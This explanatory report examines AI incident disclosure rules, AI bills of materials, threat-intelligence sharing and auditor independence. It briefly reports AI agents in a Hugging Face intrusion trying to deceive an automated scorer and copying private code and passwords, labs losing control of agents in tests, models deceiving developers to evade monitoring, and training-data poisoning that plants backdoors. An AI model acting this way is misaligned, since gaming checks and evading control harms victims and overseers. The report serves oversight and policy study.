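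California's law covers unreleased models as well as released ones, because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

But California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers the following events:

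- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

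Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, so only the last item seems relevant. The agents did try to deceive an automated scorer, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. A regulator could argue that this behaviour was reportable, but a company could reply that cheating on a test did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Because the law was written for disasters, an attack that copies a company's private code and steals its passwords may be too minor to require a report.

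### Who learns what

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing practices. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27.

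If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public heard about no more than a third of the incidents. The figures may not be comparable, because a company and a prosecutor may define losing control differently. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand such behaviour, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. No court has tested the allegations yet. But Bonta's office had served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and if the complaint is accurate, investigators obtained information that customers and the press did not have.

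Incident reports to California are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary of these reports, which could reveal trends but probably not whether a particular company was a victim. Large developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises their risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to list past incidents.

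In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give customers who build products on them documentation about the model's capabilities, limits, technical requirements and training data. Under the code of practice, providers normally have 14 days to answer requests for more information. The documentation helps customers plan their defences, but it does not include alerts about attacks.

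European privacy law requires a provider that handles personal data on a customer's behalf to tell the customer about a data breach without undue delay. But Hugging Face was OpenAI's victim, not a customer whose data OpenAI was processing, so this duty would not have required OpenAI to warn it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web. A trace could show a victim how the attackers got in, what they copied and what they tried next. But it may also contain stolen passwords and other victims' private data. The provider could give each victim the parts that concern it, then publish an edited version once the victims have replaced their passwords and repaired their systems.

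### Bills of materials

When a flaw in the widely used logging library Log4j became public in December 2021, many companies did not know which of their programs contained the library. A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions, so a security team can search for an affected component. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The two main formats for such lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for both.

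For a hosted support assistant, a useful bill might include:

| Component | What the provider would list | What a customer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated version, numerical precision and a hash of the weights | Check whether a newly discovered backdoor affects it |
| Training data | Sources, collection dates and any outside contractors | Check whether a poisoned dataset went into it |
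| Safeguards | Versions of the classifiers, system prompt and router | Decide whether to repeat its security tests |
| Serving software | Names and versions of the main libraries | Check for known flaws |
| Tools | Where each tool runs and which networks it can reach | Find routes by which data could leave |
| Other companies | Cloud hosts and tool suppliers | Know whom to ask for logs after an attack |

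A company that downloads a program can scan the files to check the list of components, but a customer of a hosted model has to trust the provider. Attestation could confirm the hash of the weights but not where the training data came from.

Listing every document in the training data would be impractical, but a short description may be too vague. The entry "public web pages", for example, would be accurate whether or not those pages included the few hundred poisoned documents that can plant a backdoor. A list of sources and dates would at least let a provider or auditor narrow the search after someone discovered a poisoned site.

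Providers publish little of this now. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the researchers had also revised the criteria. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about training data and about how people use their models after release. One criterion covers how a company gets its data, whether by crawling the web, buying it, collecting it from its own products or other means. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* finds that OpenAI describes some of its methods but does not clearly state which ones it uses. A security team worried about poisoning would want to know the methods, because each source gives different people a chance to tamper with the data.

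### Change notices and shared threat intelligence

A bill of materials goes out of date when the provider changes the service, so customers would also need change notices. A useful notice would cover when the change began, which models and regions it affected, what kind of component changed, whether the provider expected any effect on security, and whether customers could stay on the old version.

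Such a notice might have helped during Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025. Anthropic didn't know about the fault at first, so it couldn't have warned customers. But a routine notice of its 29 August routing change would have given a team that was getting strange answers a possible cause to investigate other than an attack.

A large provider may change its systems many times a day, and customers would soon ignore an email about each change. A machine-readable feed would let each customer choose which changes should trigger new tests. Brundage and colleagues propose audit certificates that would name the model version and safety configuration they covered, and lapse if either changed materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change has to be to count as material.

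Threat intelligence is information about attackers that helps others defend themselves. For an attack that used a hosted model, the provider could share network addresses, file hashes, the text of planted instructions, the destinations of tool calls and the times when the agent was active. It could also state how confident it was in each item and how long the item would likely stay useful. In an attack like ShadowLeak, a customer could search its mailboxes for the planted instructions, and other providers could look for accounts that used them.

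Providers already share some of this privately. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Anthropic also gave indicators from the GTG-1002 case to organisations it had sharing agreements with. A hospital or small manufacturer probably has no such agreement, so it depends on whatever its security suppliers pass on. Providers could send potential victims a shorter alert with only what they need to search their own systems.

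### Would disclosure help attackers?

A detailed account of a classifier's weaknesses would help an attacker. Anthropic gives this as one reason to let evaluators see sensitive information and publish only their evidence and conclusions. The company made a similar argument in November, when METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drove the speedup could give others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

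But customers often don't need the dangerous details. When Microsoft fixed the gap in Copilot's audit log, it could have told customers that entries from before 18 August 2025 might be incomplete. The fix was already in place, so an attacker could have gained little from this, but a company investigating an old leak would have known not to rely on its log. The argument for secrecy is stronger while a flaw remains open or investigators are still watching the attacker. In those cases a provider can warn victims privately and publish later.

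### Trade secrets and redactions

Information that reveals a model's risks can also be valuable to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that providers worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The presence of observers could make it harder for staff to speak freely, and exclusive contracts would reduce an already small supply of experts.

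Anthropic's arrangement with METR addresses part of this concern well because it limits redactions to listed categories. METR can also describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce can say publicly if the removals materially affected its conclusions, so readers would at least know that important evidence was missing.

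### Conclusions that go out of date

An audit of a hosted model may take months, but the provider can change the model in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine each new model when it is released, and use automated tools to monitor the API continuously. Findings about things that change slowly, such as whether staff can stop a dangerous test, could stay useful for many months.

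Even audits frequent enough to stay up to date could fail to predict what an agent will do on a customer's network. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

### Auditors who depend on the company

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies also run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An auditor that fears losing a much larger contract may soften an unwelcome finding even if its audit fee is guaranteed.

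Financial auditors often have to limit how much of their income comes from one client, typically to 10 or 15%. This limit would be hard to apply to auditors of frontier AI. To keep a $1 million audit below 10% of its income, a firm would need to earn more than $10 million a year. A firm that audited only the six signatories of the White House accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each, so it would need other kinds of clients or a higher limit.

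Refusing payment helps an auditor stay independent, but it can still depend on the company for access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides which requests for access to grant. The two also plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, which gives Transluce some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Transluce's best protection is its plan to publish which requests OpenAI approved and declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

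Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of financial ties, an official body to oversee the auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want researchers to develop ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the companies being audited, and they would not let those companies fund third-level audits. Experts appointed by the European Commission would depend less on a provider's goodwill, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses them access.
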